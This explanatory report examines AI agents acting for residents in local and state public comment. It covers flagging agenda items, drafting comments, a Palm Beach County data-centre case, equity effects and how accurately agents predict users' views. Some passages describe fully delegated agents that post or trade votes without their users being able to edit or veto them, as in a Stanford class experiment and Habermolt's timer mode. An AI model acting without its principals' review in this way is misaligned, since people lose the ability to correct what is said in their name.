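# AI agents as proxies for citizens in local and state public participation

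## What would an AI agent do for a citizen in local and state government?

Public participation in local and state government is how residents find out what a city council, school board or state agency is about to decide, and tell officials what they think beforehand. In the United States, most of it takes the form of public comment, which is a spoken or written statement from a member of the public to the government body making the decision. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task for a particular person with little supervision, and it could do much of this work for a resident. In March 2026, Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, listed some of the jobs in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. Agents could monitor council and school board meetings, flag the decisions that affect their users, and file comments on proposed regulations. Bolder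 proposals would also have agents bargain and vote.

A small zoning change illustrates the work an agent would do. The city commission of Sarasota, Florida, was scheduled to consider rezoning about 1.27 acres on the south side of Alderman Street at 9 a.m. on Monday 20 April 2026. A lawyer for the retirement centre that owns the land had applied to change the zoning from "Residential Multiple Family 5" to "Downtown Edge" (City of Sarasota, 2026). This was the second reading, so the ordinance had already come before the commission once. The city also accepted online comments for a limited time.

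Suppose a tenant across the street works on Monday mornings. Without an agent, she has to notice the case, work out what "Downtown Edge" would let someone build, discover that the vote is on a workday, and write something before the deadline. She also starts late. In Tampa, up the coast, the city's *Rezoning ("REZ") & Special Use II ("SU2") Schedule* (2026) required a developer who wanted a hearing on 9 April to apply by 15 December, and set 10 March as the deadline for notifying the public. The applicant and the city's reviewers therefore had twelve weeks with the plans before the notice deadline, which left the neighbours thirty days until the hearing.

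With an agent, she might hear of the case in December. Some cities make this easy. Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, lets anyone search rezoning petitions online. The agent would match the application to her address, compare what the two zones allow, and ask what she thinks. If she objected, it would draft a comment for her to correct, file it on time, and tell her afterwards how the commission voted. The commission might well approve the rezoning anyway, but she would have had four months to think about it, and taking part would perhaps have taken twenty minutes of her time.

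In Phoenix, an agent could tell a resident about a rezoning vote they might otherwise miss. The planning commission hears rezonings on a Thursday, and the city council adopts them about a month later, on a Wednesday at 2:30 p.m. The City of Phoenix's *2026 Rezoning Hearing Schedule* (2025) requires letters and signs for the council date only if someone has appealed the case. A resident who missed the hearing on 5 March might therefore get no further notice of the vote on 8 April, but an agent could find the date in the public calendar.

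### How officials take comment

Every state has an open-meetings law that makes public bodies announce their meetings. The announcement normally comes with an agenda, a numbered list of what the body will take up. California's Brown Act requires cities to post the agenda at least 72 hours before a regular meeting, so a resident who checks once a week can miss it.

Items that staff consider routine go on the consent agenda, which the governing body passes as a group without discussion. The consent agenda can include rezonings. tldrgov's *City Council Zoning Meeting* (2026), a machine-generated summary of a February meeting in Charlotte, lists ten consent items that the council could approve in one motion, except for any that a council member asked the clerk to pull. At the April meeting, according to tldrgov's summary, five rezonings passed on consent, while the council voted separately on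 three others and denied one. A Charlotte resident who objects to a consent item therefore needs to reach a council member before the motion and get them to pull it.

For some decisions, especially zoning, the law requires a public hearing where the applicant, city staff and residents speak about one item before the vote. What officials must do with the testimony varies by state. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Snyder* (1993), Florida's Supreme Court held that a local body deciding on the rezoning of a particular property acts rather like a court and needs evidence in the record to support its decision. In such a hearing, a neighbour's photographs of a flooded street can matter much more than forty people saying they dislike the project.

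Outside hearings, residents speak in general comment periods with time limits. A regular attendee of Lansing meetings told WKAR, in *Mid-Michigan communities grapple with long, late public meetings* (2026), that someone who arrives for a seven o'clock meeting may wait until ten or eleven to speak for three minutes. The mayor of neighbouring East Lansing, where about half the council's meetings since October had run past 11 p.m., also complained that tired people were trying to think through complex issues.

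Cities keep changing these rules, which changes what a useful comment looks like. Long Beach, California, takes comment at several points in a meeting. In October 2026 its council was due to vote on moving most of it into one 90-minute period at the start, with 60 seconds per person at most meetings, as Donegan reported in *Anger mounts at plan to limit public comment at City Council meetings*. Zoning hearings would keep their own comment periods. On other items, residents would have to speak before staff presented, so whoever prepared the comment, human or agent, would have to guess what the staff report would contain. Residents can't count on a chance to speak everywhere. Cleveland's council took no public comment at its regular meetings for 90 years, then heard 183 comments in the first year after it began allowing them, according to Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Public Comment*.

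Public comment informs a council's decision but does not bind it, and the council usually has few obligations to speakers once their time is up. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, describes a planning committee hearing in London, Ontario, where the last speaker used her five minutes to argue that the hearing had come too late to influence anything. The chair then closed the hearing, and the committee went straight to motions, debate and a unanimous vote.

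State agencies rely more on written comments, and their duties to respond can be heavier. In rulemaking, an agency proposes a regulation, takes comments and adopts a final text. California agencies must allow at least 45 days for written comment. They must then summarise each objection or recommendation about the proposal and explain how they changed the text in response, or why they did not. They may answer repetitive comments as a group, so extra copies of a form letter add nothing to what they must explain. An agency can reject every comment, but it must answer a new and specific point in writing even if only one person raises it. Other states require less of their agencies.

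### What residents use comment for

*What does the public want their local government to hear?* (Ge, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,559 comments from 259 council meetings in 15 Michigan cities in 2023. The researchers transcribed the recordings by machine, labelled 913 comments from seven of the cities by hand, and trained classifiers on those labels to sort the rest. Nearly nine in ten comments asked the council to act or to pay attention to a problem. Of these, about 94 percent named a local matter, most often public services, housing or public works. About 83 percent raised a wider concern, such as fair and open government, public safety or affordability.

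The nine-in-ten figure looks reliable, because only 12 percent of the hand-labelled comments were announcements or other statements that asked for nothing. The sorting by topic is less reliable, because the classifiers had trouble with speakers who assumed their audience shared their knowledge, such as one who came to support "EC4" without explaining what it was.

The average comment lasted 136 seconds and was about 350 words long. One speaker in Ann Arbor asked the council to deny a conditional zoning request, argued that courts had ruled against that kind of zoning, and pointed out that the city could lawfully approve the same site plan by another route. This is an excellent comment, but it would be hard to write without a lawyer or a lot of free time. Some comments addressed issues beyond the city. At one Ann Arbor meeting in December 2023, 45 of the 51 comments were about a ceasefire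 in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and speakers asked the council for a resolution.

Ge and colleagues counted what people asked for but did not track whether they got it, and all 15 cities are in one state. Still, most people who come to the microphone want a particular body to do a particular thing. This suggests that a useful agent would have to know which body has the power to grant the request and on what date, not just produce fluent opinions about housing.

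### From watching to voting

The tasks that a resident might give to an agent form a scale, from the least handed over to the most.

| Task | What the agent does | What is left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Reads notices, agendas and transcripts | Nothing, until something turns up |
| Flag | Picks out items that affect the user | Deciding whether to care |
| Explain | Sets out what would change, who decides and when | Forming a view |
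| Draft | Puts the user's view into a comment | Correcting and approving the text |
| Submit | Files the comment or signs the user up to speak | Giving approval, either each time or in advance |
| Speak | Delivers a statement and answers questions | Setting limits on what it may say |
| Negotiate | Bargains with other agents over terms | Setting aims, and accepting or refusing the deal |
| Vote | Casts a ballot | Nothing, unless the agent asks |

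Parts of the upper half already exist. More than 2,800 local governments had posted meetings on YouTube by 2022, according to *PublicSpeak* (2025), which presents a method for extracting the public's remarks from such recordings. These are a minority of local governments, since the country has 19,491 municipal governments alone. In New York, Noel Hidalgo announced a demonstration of open tools that connect AI systems to information about city and state government (*BetaBagels 017*, 2026). Hidalgo opens the announcement by asking whether people can trust what an AI tool tells them about that government.

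tldrgov's summary of the February meeting in Charlotte puts the label "Defer Failed" above a sentence reporting that the motion to defer carried unanimously. An agent that read only the label would tell its user the opposite of what happened. *Council approves rezoning for 69acre Northwest subdivision*, an AI-written news item, opens by warning that AI makes mistakes and refers readers to the full video. By contrast, City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) introduces an AI feature that is for the people who attend and document public meetings and does not replace them.

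Flagging gives the agent more discretion than its place near the top of the table suggests. If the agent decides that a sewer contract isn't worth mentioning, the user never hears of the contract, so she can't correct that decision the way she could correct a bad draft on her screen.

AI agents are technically close to being able to speak at public meetings. A state law required larger California cities to set up phone-in comment in the summer of 2026, and an agent could call in with a synthetic voice. Whether officials have to listen to it is a legal question, which California legislators took up in SB 1159. At least one agent has already spoken openly for a named person in print. The newsletter The Renovator published an essay written entirely by the personal agent of Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, with an introduction by Tang.

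Negotiating on citizens' behalf would be a newer role for agents. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* takes its title from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that neighbours could settle conflicts over nuisances among themselves if bargaining took no money or effort. Agents might bring both close to zero. The neighbours' agents and the developer's could negotiate the height of a wall for a week without anyone giving up an evening. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a harsher experiment in Hall's class at Stanford, in which thirty students' agents traded votes on shareholder proposals in a simulated legislature. The students could watch but could not edit, redirect or veto what their agents did.

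In partial offloading, the user hands some tasks to the agent and keeps the others, such as forming the view and approving what goes out. In full delegation, the agent chooses the issue, forms the position and acts without consulting the user. On this scale, the agent usually shifts from helping the user to replacing them at "submit". Before that step, nothing reaches the government without the user's knowledge. From that step on, the agent's role depends on its mandate, meaning what the user has authorised it to do, on which subjects and for how long. An agent that files a text its user has read, or reads that text aloud at a hearing, is still doing clerical work.

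A standing instruction is harder to classify. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions a British service that lets a citizen register an objection to, say, housing projects, then automatically submits it against every such project under review. The citizen has a view about housing in general, but planners receive objections to specific projects on which no one has formed a view. The technology need be no more advanced than a mailing list, yet this is very nearly full delegation.

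Casting a ballot is the most extreme of the tasks an agent might do for a citizen, and it gets most of the attention. But a person votes once or twice a year, while councils and agencies make decisions every week.

### Mediators, twins and delegates

Public comment is mostly one-way. In deliberation, people hear one another's reasons and may change their minds. This takes more effort from everyone, and researchers have used AI in quite different roles to support it.

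In AI-mediated deliberation, people discuss an issue while an AI summarises their views or drafts common statements. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which turns a group's opinions into statements it might accept. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a large British study in which the machine got better ratings than human mediators. Participants still have to turn up, read, write and come back for the next round, so the method reaches only those with time for it.

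A digital twin is a model built from a person's data to predict what that person would say or choose, without the person having to attend a meeting. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo fine-tuned language models on Brazilians' preferences among policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, and tested how well the models predicted choices left out of the training data. A city could use such a model to estimate what neighbours who miss a hearing think of a rezoning. But those neighbours would not have expressed a view themselves, and they might never find out what the model had predicted for them.

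In AI-delegated deliberation, agents take part in a discussion on behalf of absent users, who can correct them. On Habermolt, a public platform that Low and colleagues built, the agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the answers. In each discussion, it posts an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks candidate statements of the group's common position. The user can later edit or withdraw any of this.

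The platform has two modes, one for offloading and one for full delegation. In the first, the user sends the agent into a particular discussion, and the agent interviews the user on that topic before joining. In the second, the user sets a timer. Each time it goes off, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough, and posts without asking. Users can make corrections afterwards, but this helps only those who go back and check what the agent posted.

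### Where the idea came from

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, dates the idea to a conversation in Santiago de Chile on 11 January 2018. He called it augmented democracy and presented it in a TED talk. In *Augmented Democracy*, he explains that he started from disappointment at how little people used the channels they already had for participating. Madrid had let residents vote on how to spend tens of millions of euros, but only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual had put bills to the public online for over a decade and got a few thousand votes on each. In the talk, according to The Singju Post's transcript, he called this a "cognitive bandwidth problem". He argued that people lack the attention for so many decisions, and that another way to communicate does not give them more.

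Hidalgo proposed a digital twin that would predict how its user would vote on each bill before the national legislature. The user would choose the prediction algorithm from an open market and could switch at any time. Hidalgo wanted experiments with the twins to be unofficial and non-binding, and he wrote that the technology was not ready. He also imagined that a society could choose what share of decisions to give the twins, from one in a million to most of them. When TED summarised the idea in a Twitter poll, 47 percent were in favour, although many mistakenly thought the system would vote for politicians on their behalf.

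In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys criticize every proposal of this kind since 2018 for giving the person no further say in how the twin represents them. That is unfair to Hidalgo, whose design let users correct wrong predictions and withdraw their data at any time. His design did not, however, include an agent that argues for the user.

Later writers gave the agent a more direct role in political decisions. In *One Person, One Bot* (2025), Lavi proposed giving each citizen an AI agent to act as their political delegate, as a way to return to direct democracy. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, October 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest that AI could fairly soon advise people on how to vote, but they consider a proxy that casts the vote far more speculative. They also worry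 that people who leave politics to software will lose the habit of taking part.

The most useful part of Schneier and Sanders's proposal is a rule about when the agent should consult the user. It must ask her about a new question unless her past votes and conversations clearly show where she stands. The same agent would therefore be a full delegate on some questions and an assistant on others, depending on its own estimate of how well it knows her. Schneier and Sanders see the danger in relying on that estimate and suggest a check. The proxy guesses her answer to a new question, real or invented, and she tells it whether the guess was right. After enough of these tests, the proxy can better judge how often to consult her, and she can better judge how far to trust it. People differ in how many wrong guesses they will tolerate, so each user would set how often the proxy has to consult her.

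## What could residents gain from such an agent?

A civic agent could save residents time, warn them about decisions they can still influence, and help them write comments that officials can use. The people who speak to councils today are a small and rather unusual group. An agent could make local politics more equal, but that is harder to predict because it depends on who uses it.

### Who speaks now

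The best evidence comes from California. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) uses recordings of more than 25,000 council meetings held between 2015 and 2024 in 115 cities, which are home to about half the state's population. Software transcribed the audio and separated the voices, and a language model identified speakers by name, usually from how they introduced themselves.

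Martin and Venugopal searched the voter records for each member of the public who spoke at meetings from 2018 on, allowing for names that the software had misspelled. They found about 70 percent of the speakers. The voter records gave each speaker's age, sex, party and an estimate of race or ethnicity. Property records for the speaker's address showed whether the speaker owned the home.

| | Speakers | Registered voters who did not speak |
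|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| Democrats | 53.7% | 48.2% |
| Homeowners | 74.0% | 70.3% |

The racial gap is the largest, at 16 points. The white share of 2022 voters exceeded the white share of adult citizens by only about 7 points, so speakers at public meetings are considerably less representative than voters. Unmatched names were slightly less likely to belong to white people, which may inflate the gap a little.

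The homeowner gap looks surprisingly small, partly because the table covers only registered voters and so leaves out non-citizens and everyone else who has not registered. About 70 percent of the voters in the table own their homes, while the Census Bureau puts California's homeownership rate at around 55 percent. Speakers therefore probably differ more from residents in general than from voters. Planning meetings may also be more lopsided than council meetings. Martin and Venugopal cite a 2019 finding by Einstein, Palmer and Glick that owners made up 78 percent of attendees in one town near Boston and 61 percent of its population.

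Only about one registered voter in a thousand speaks at a council meeting in a given year. Of those who do, roughly a quarter speak again, and these repeat speakers account for 62 percent of all appearances.

Hearing from more people might not change many council votes. In the California recordings, 87 percent of votes were unanimous and about 1 percent of motions failed. A resident who first hears of an item on the night of the vote has probably missed the stage when someone could have changed it. Residents may have somewhat more influence on land use, which draws the biggest crowds and has the highest share of close votes, although fewer than 4 percent of land use issues ended in a close vote. An agent would therefore help most residents more by alerting them early than by improving their speeches.

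### What late notice cost in Palm Beach County

Project Tango was the code name for an AI data centre planned for 202 acres in western Palm Beach County, Florida. The site lies across a canal from Arden, a community of 2,300 homes with a new elementary school. The landowner, PBA Holdings, already had permission for about 206,000 square feet of data centre, and in October 2025 it applied for nearly 1.8 million.

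The plan went before the county's Zoning Commission, which advises the elected county commissioners, on 4 December. It started on the consent agenda, according to Palm Beach County's *Zoning Application Staff Report* (2026). After it was removed, twelve people submitted comment cards opposing the plan, and one of their complaints was where the county had placed it on the agenda. The Zoning Commission backed the plan 7 to 2, according to a later Palm Beach County staff report (2026). The elected commissioners were due to consider it six days later.

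Residents said they had learned of the proposal only at the beginning of December, according to Stet News' *Neighborhood outrage knocks data center off fast track* (2025). The county's notice rules make this plausible. Palm Beach County (2025) addressed its courtesy notice to owners of property within 1,000 feet of the site. County staff put the distance to the neighbouring residential land at about 1,150 feet, so many people in Arden may never have received the letter. The county offered agendas and reports one week before each hearing, which for the first hearing was Thanksgiving (Palm Beach County, 2025).

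Approval on 10 December would have been the last public vote on the project. The developers planned to settle water use, noise and the site plan afterwards, with county staff checking that they met the conditions. Brutus (2025) reported in *Palm Beach County postpones 200-acre 'Project Tango' AI data center* that more than 50 residents spoke and the commissioners unanimously postponed the case.

During the extra months, the developers cut the data centre to about 1.03 million square feet and produced a noise assessment, which the December application had lacked. In July, 51 people handed in cards, all opposed, and the Zoning Commission voted 6 to 0 against the plan, though it had supported a larger version in December. The elected commissioners then rejected it 5 to 1, after a hearing that lasted more than 12 hours and needed overflow rooms (Brutus, 2026, *'Not compatible': Palm Beach County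 rejects controversial Project Tango AI data center*).

Late notice hurt everyone here, including the developers, who could have redesigned their project before the public row instead of after it. The outcome is also less final than it looked, because the commissioners denied the application "without prejudice" (Hoffman, *Palm Beach County commissioners reject Project Tango AI data center*, 2026). PBA then challenged the denial under a state dispute-resolution law, and its lawyer argued that the commissioners had given in to "public hysteria" (Stet News, *Project Tango Take 2*, 2026). By late November a new public hearing was near (Engelhardt, *Project Tango lawyer threatened county*, 2026).

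Arden's residents did all this without agents, so their case shows the value of time and only indirectly supports the value of software. They also had the advantage of living in a 2,300-home community next to a very large project, with plenty of people to spread the word and a homeowners' association that sent a lawyer to the July zoning hearing. An agent would matter more to forty tenants beside a proposed asphalt plant, who have no association and whom nobody is likely to write about.

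Residents who feel shut out of hearings can object in other, blunter ways. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit the centres in 40. Of the 38 measures on a September list, 31 had qualified through citizens' petitions. Sanchez suspects that residents petitioned because the ordinary process looked closed to them or because they did not know it existed. He adds that a yes-or-no vote is a poor way to set details such as noise limits, which a hearing can set.

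### How flagging works

Flagging has four steps, and Project Tango would have tested every one of them.

The agent first works out which bodies govern the user's address, then downloads their agendas, staff reports, notices and transcripts as they appear. Agendas come late in the process, but an agent that also read new planning applications might have found Tango in October or November, if the county had put the file online when it arrived.

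Next, the agent extracts the decision, the body that will make it, the date and the deadline for comment. The main request in the Tango staff report was "to add square footage and modify phasing on 202.67 acres". This doesn't mention a data centre, so a keyword alert that searched only the main request would have missed it. The only hint in the headings was a second request, about parking spaces for "Data Information and Processing". The documents also gave different locations. The courtesy notice placed the site about 3.7 miles west of a road, while the later staff report placed it 3.4 miles west of the same road. Language models can interpret this kind of prose well, but the agent would still have to look up the parcel numbers on a map to identify the project's neighbours.

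The third step is to match the decision to the user. The simplest test is distance. A user who worries about noise could set a radius of two miles instead of the county's 1,000 feet. The agent can also match on concerns, such as a child at the school or a long commute on Southern Boulevard. Tenants would gain most from this step, because the county addressed its notice to nearby property owners.

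Finally, the agent sends an alert with a link to the document so that the user can check it. The most useful alert about Tango would have said only that a data centre eight times the approved size was about to pass without discussion, and that there might be no later public vote.

Most agenda items do not matter to most people, so even a fairly accurate agent can send more false alarms than relevant alerts. Suppose 500 items come up and 5 matter to the user. An agent that finds 90 percent of the relevant items will catch 4.5 of them on average. If it also flags 2 percent of the other 495 by mistake, it adds 9.9 false alarms. The user gets about 14 alerts, of which a little under a third are relevant.

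In general, if *p* is the share of items that matter, *r* the share of those that the agent finds, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are relevant is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Because *p* is only 1 percent here, small changes in *f* greatly change this share. The table compares the agent in the example with a more cautious one and a more selective one.

| Relevant items found | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Relevant alerts | Relevant items missed |
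|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 14.4 | 4.5 (31%) | 0.5 |
| 98% | 5% | 29.7 | 4.9 (17%) | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.5% | 6.0 | 3.5 (59%) | 1.5 |

A resident could realistically face roughly 500 items a year. The California cities averaged about 26 council meetings a year with 13 or 14 issues at each, or roughly 350 issues, and residents are also affected by the decisions of a planning commission, a school board and a county. Fourteen alerts would therefore work out to about one a month.

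Missing an item can mean that the user misses the only hearing on it, which is worse than losing a minute to a false alarm. This favors the second row of the table, provided that the user keeps reading the alerts. Someone who gets thirty alerts and finds twenty-five of them useless may well switch them off, and would then miss the useful ones too. The agent could also send a monthly list of everything it left out, one line per item, so that the user could skim it and correct its model of her interests.

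The alert also has to give the right date, and hearing dates change. In December the commissioners postponed the Tango case to 23 April, and the county later postponed it again to 15 July, according to Palm Beach County's July staff report. An agent that never rechecked the April date would have sent its user to the hearing almost three months early. A wrong date could be worse than no alert, since the user would stop looking.

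Some decisions never appear on an agenda. On 7 October 2026, less than three months after the commissioners rejected Tango, county staff administratively approved an expansion of PBA's existing data centre permission from about 200,000 square feet to nearly 700,000 (Engelhardt, 2026, *Project Tango grows*). An agent that read only the commissioners' agendas would have told its user that the project was over.

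Secrecy is a harder limit, because agents can only read what someone has published. To find out the rest, residents need a reporter or a neighbour who knows somebody at the county. Florida law lets officials keep a prospective tenant's name out of public records, according to Stet News' *Massive data storage facility on fast track* (2025), which is why Tango had a code name. In Louisiana, nondisclosure agreements hid a technology company's negotiations with state and local officials from nearby residents. *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (Hawkins, 2026) describes the tactic as common in data centre deals across the country.

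### Tools that do part of the job

Several tools already do the collecting and extracting, mostly for past meetings. The website citymeetings.nyc covers New York's public proceedings. Its page on one hearing, *Committee on Technology* (2024), summarizes two and a quarter hours as four proposed bills and a few themes. Hearing Hearings offers summaries and transcripts of 46 New York City Council hearings, including several on the 2027 budget. These sites are useful to someone who already knows which hearing to open.

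Palm Beach County had something similar in Citizen Portal's *Zoning commission postpones American Heritage School hearing to Dec. 4* (2025), an AI-written summary of the Zoning Commission's November meeting, the last before Tango came up. But residents can't learn about a new item at the next meeting from a summary of the last one.

How far to trust such tools depends on the use. PublicSpeak finds the public's remarks in recordings, and Martin and Venugopal tested their own software for a similar task against 1,300 speakers whom people had labelled by hand. The software agreed with the human labels 87 percent of the time on whether a speaker belonged to the government. Where both the software and the human had found a name, the surnames matched exactly in 74 percent of cases, and most of the errors came from attaching a real name to the wrong stretch of speech. This accuracy is good enough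 for averages over 100,000 speakers, but far too low for an agent to tell its user that a particular neighbour spoke against her extension.

City Bureau, a Chicago civic journalism organisation, has built a tool for upcoming meetings. The organisation trains and pays local people, called Documenters, to attend public meetings and take notes. Many Documenters told it that they spent the first half of an unfamiliar meeting working out what was going on. Board members often did not give their names, and everyone else seemed to know what had happened at the previous meeting.

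The tool, called the Contextualizer Brief, produces a short memo before the meeting. It covers the agency's background, regular speakers, recent topics and the jargon likely to come up. An AI drafts the memo from more than 15,000 sets of observations by past Documenters, and human editors who know the subject correct and finish it. City Bureau spent ten months designing the tool with Documenters and staff in Chicago, Detroit and Cleveland.

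A resident going to her first zoning hearing could use this memo. It would be difficult to produce one everywhere, though, because the AI is summarising a decade of notes by people who attended the meetings, and most towns have no such notes. An agent in those towns would have to rely on official minutes and machine transcripts, which leave out much of what a regular attendee would notice, and no local editor would check the result.

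### Help with being heard

Knowing about a hearing is of little use to someone who cannot follow it or get to it. An agent's help with these problems would be less novel than flagging hearings, but it might matter more to some residents.

An obvious benefit is translation. An agent could turn a staff report into plain Vietnamese, answer a resident's questions about it, and translate her reply into English. It could then translate the English draft back so that she could check whether it kept her meaning. Ordinary translation can easily lose the technical meanings of zoning terms like "variance" and "setback", so the back-translation should explain those terms. A written comment in good English would also spare her from splitting her time at the microphone with an interpreter. California's Brown Act generally addresses that problem by giving people who use a translator at least twice the normal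 time.

The physical demands of a meeting often make it hard for disabled residents to take part. Few people with chronic pain could sit through the 12-hour hearing on Tango. An agent could watch the stream, tell its user when her item was about to start, and caption the discussion for someone who is deaf. It could also describe a site plan to a blind user or take dictation from someone who cannot type.

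The pandemic provides some evidence that easier access brings such people in. Ninety-six of the California cities let residents comment live by phone or video, and 61 of them later stopped, at different times. Martin and Venugopal compared the cities that had stopped with those that had not yet. In places where speakers had been older than average, their mean age fell by 3.6 years after remote comment ended. A plausible explanation is that older people with health or mobility problems had been phoning in and then dropped out. The voter records do not show who has a disability, so this remains a guess.

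Besides correcting grammar, an agent could help residents relate their comments to the standards officials must apply. Palm Beach County's code bars commissioners from approving a request that fails any of several standards, including consistency with the county's long-term plan. The plan allowed only light industry on the Tango site, and defines it as activity that does not usually spread noise, vibration or other nuisances beyond its own lot. County staff had classed data centres as light industry because they understood all the activity to take place inside the building.

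A resident who knew this would see that the hum was her best argument, because a project whose noise crossed the canal might not be light industry. A comment about falling house prices does not address that standard. The Zoning Commission accepted the noise argument in July, reasoning that an AI campus of this size behaves more like heavy industry. By then the opponents had an independent review by Santiago Lattanzio, who pointed out that the developer's acoustic model included five fans and five chillers. He estimated that the building would need about 180 cooling modules.

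The definition of light industry is in the middle of a long staff report, and an agent could find it in seconds. It could also compare the sound study with the rest of the application and ask why the numbers of chillers differed. This speed would have helped residents, because the last part of the sound assessment was dated only nine days before the July zoning hearing. The agent could not supply what residents know from living there. One Arden homeowner, Franklin Trujillo, recorded the noise he already heard at his house and played it to the commissioners. A good agent would have told him which standard his recording was relevant to.

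Local procedure matters too, and a confident amateur can get it wrong. Mayor Sara Baxter, who represented the area, came out against Tango before the July hearing. Commissioners must stay unbiased until they have heard the case, so she had to recuse herself, and her supporters lost a likely vote. An agent that advised its user to extract a promise from her commissioner would be giving advice that is normal in politics but bad in a zoning case. Even the basic rules vary between cities. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a survey on AI-assisted participation in two cities, begins by asking residents whether their council lets the public speak. The correct answer is that people may speak about agenda items in Seattle and about anything in Ann Arbor.

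### Who would benefit

Arden's association could send a lawyer, who got ten minutes to speak at the July zoning hearing. An agent gives people without an association or a lawyer a rough substitute, which is the best reason to hope that agents would make participation more equal. That hope assumes people stay silent because taking part is too burdensome.

Martin and Venugopal express this idea in a simple model adapted from a classic theory of voting. A person attends a meeting when *B* + *D* > *C*. *B* is the benefit the person expects from influencing the decision, *D* is the satisfaction of speaking up, and *C* is the cost in time, travel and childcare. An agent would clearly reduce *C*. It might also raise *B* by telling people that a decision affects them. But renters may expect little benefit because they think the council listens to owners, and an agent can't do much about that.

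The record of remote comment is not encouraging, since easier access did not make speakers look like the electorate. Across all the cities, ending remote comment reduced the number of speakers by about 1.8 per meeting, from a pre-pandemic average of 16, and this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The overall mix of speakers by age, sex, party and race did not clearly change, though speakers got younger in some cities and probably older in others. Cities with more speakers per head do not have more representative speakers either. Their age gap tends to be wider, although their gender gap is narrower.

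Agents could repeat the overrepresentation of homeowners at council meetings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 50,000 adults who own their homes and 50,000 who rent. If 30 percent of owners and 10 percent of renters use an agent, and the council hears once from each user, it will hear from 15,000 owners and 5,000 renters. Owners would then make up 75 percent of those heard, almost exactly their share of speakers at California council meetings today.

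When the two groups are the same size, the owners' share depends only on the ratio between the groups' rates of use. If 3 percent of owners and 1 percent of renters had agents, owners would still make up 75 percent. If the renters' rate in the first example doubled to 20 percent, the owners' share would fall to 60 percent, and it would reach half only if the two rates were equal. The calculation also assumes that every agent is equally active and persuasive, and a gap in the agents' influence would add to the gap in their numbers.

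The renters in this city have still gained something. If one adult in a thousand spoke each year, the rate among California's voters, the council would have heard from 100 people in total. Now it hears from 5,000 renters alone. Whether this helps them depends on how officials use the comments. A council that counts them will see the same three-to-one majority as before, but one that reads them for information might learn about mould, bus routes and evictions that no owner would have mentioned. It would have to be able to read 20,000 comments, though, a familiar problem in mass comment campaigns.

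Nobody yet knows the real rates, but there are reasons to expect a gap. Among the California cities, the share of adults with a degree was the strongest single predictor of how many people spoke. People who already attend several meetings a year would save the most time with an agent, and they would probably be among the first to get one. But renters have more to gain from flagging, because notices like Palm Beach County's do not go to them. A city could try to reach renters by offering alerts to every household when it opens a water or electricity account, or through libraries and tenants' groups. It should then count how many of the people who sign up are renters, because the total number of users would not measure the gap.

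## How does an agent know what its user would say?

An agent can submit a renter's comment to the council on time and in good English and still misstate her opinion. Fidelity is how closely what the agent says matches what she would say on the same question. She can easily check it if she reads every draft. Fidelity matters more when she does not, because the agent then has to predict what she would say.

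Suppose the city proposes replacing the parking lane on a user's street with a bus lane. She has never talked to her agent about the street and may not have an opinion yet. The agent could interview her, look through what it remembers about her, study her past choices, or guess from what similar people think.

### What the agent can learn, and from where

The most direct method is to interview the user. In Hall's class at Stanford, students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would later be used to test an agent. Each student then talked to an agent, which saved what the student said in a file and consulted it when voting on the same proposals. Free Systems reports that the agents matched their students' votes 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips.

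Two agents got all ten votes right. One student noticed that her agent kept asking about topics she had already covered, so she told it to ask ten questions she would find really hard. The other student told his agent to argue with his answers. Free Systems finds these methods promising because agents that flipped coins would almost never produce two perfect scores in one class. But the agents were already more accurate than coin flips. If each of thirty agents had a 62 percent chance of getting any vote right, about one class in forty would have two or more perfect scores, and more would if some students were easier to predict. The methods are worth testing again, but results from one class aren't enough to show that they work.

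Interviewing the renter about the bus lane would tell the agent her actual view and any reasons she has for it. But it would take a few minutes for every new issue, and the agent was supposed to save her time.

Stored memory avoids the repetition. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues let an agent draw on the same memory of its user in every discussion. Such a memory might record that the renter takes the bus to work and that her elderly mother visits by car. The first fact could lead her to support the bus lane and the second to oppose it. The agent has to guess which matters more to her unless she has said.

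A longer memory doesn't necessarily help an agent predict its user's answers. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which over two thousand people answered 500 questions, plus 88 more for a model to predict. A small model, gpt-5.4-nano, got 57.3 percent of the answers exactly right when given a person's whole survey history, and 62.3 percent when given a structured profile suited to the task. How the agent selects what is relevant to the bus lane may therefore matter as much as how much it has stored.

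Past choices can reveal preferences that people find hard to put into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent received only the choices and another only the instructions. On 13 new pairs, the first predicted 74 percent of the person's decisions and the second 71 percent. An agent given just two past choices did as well as one given the written instructions. People seem to have trouble writing the instructions, because instructions composed by an AI worked about as well as the choices did. However, about a quarter of the subjects were easier to predict from what they wrote.

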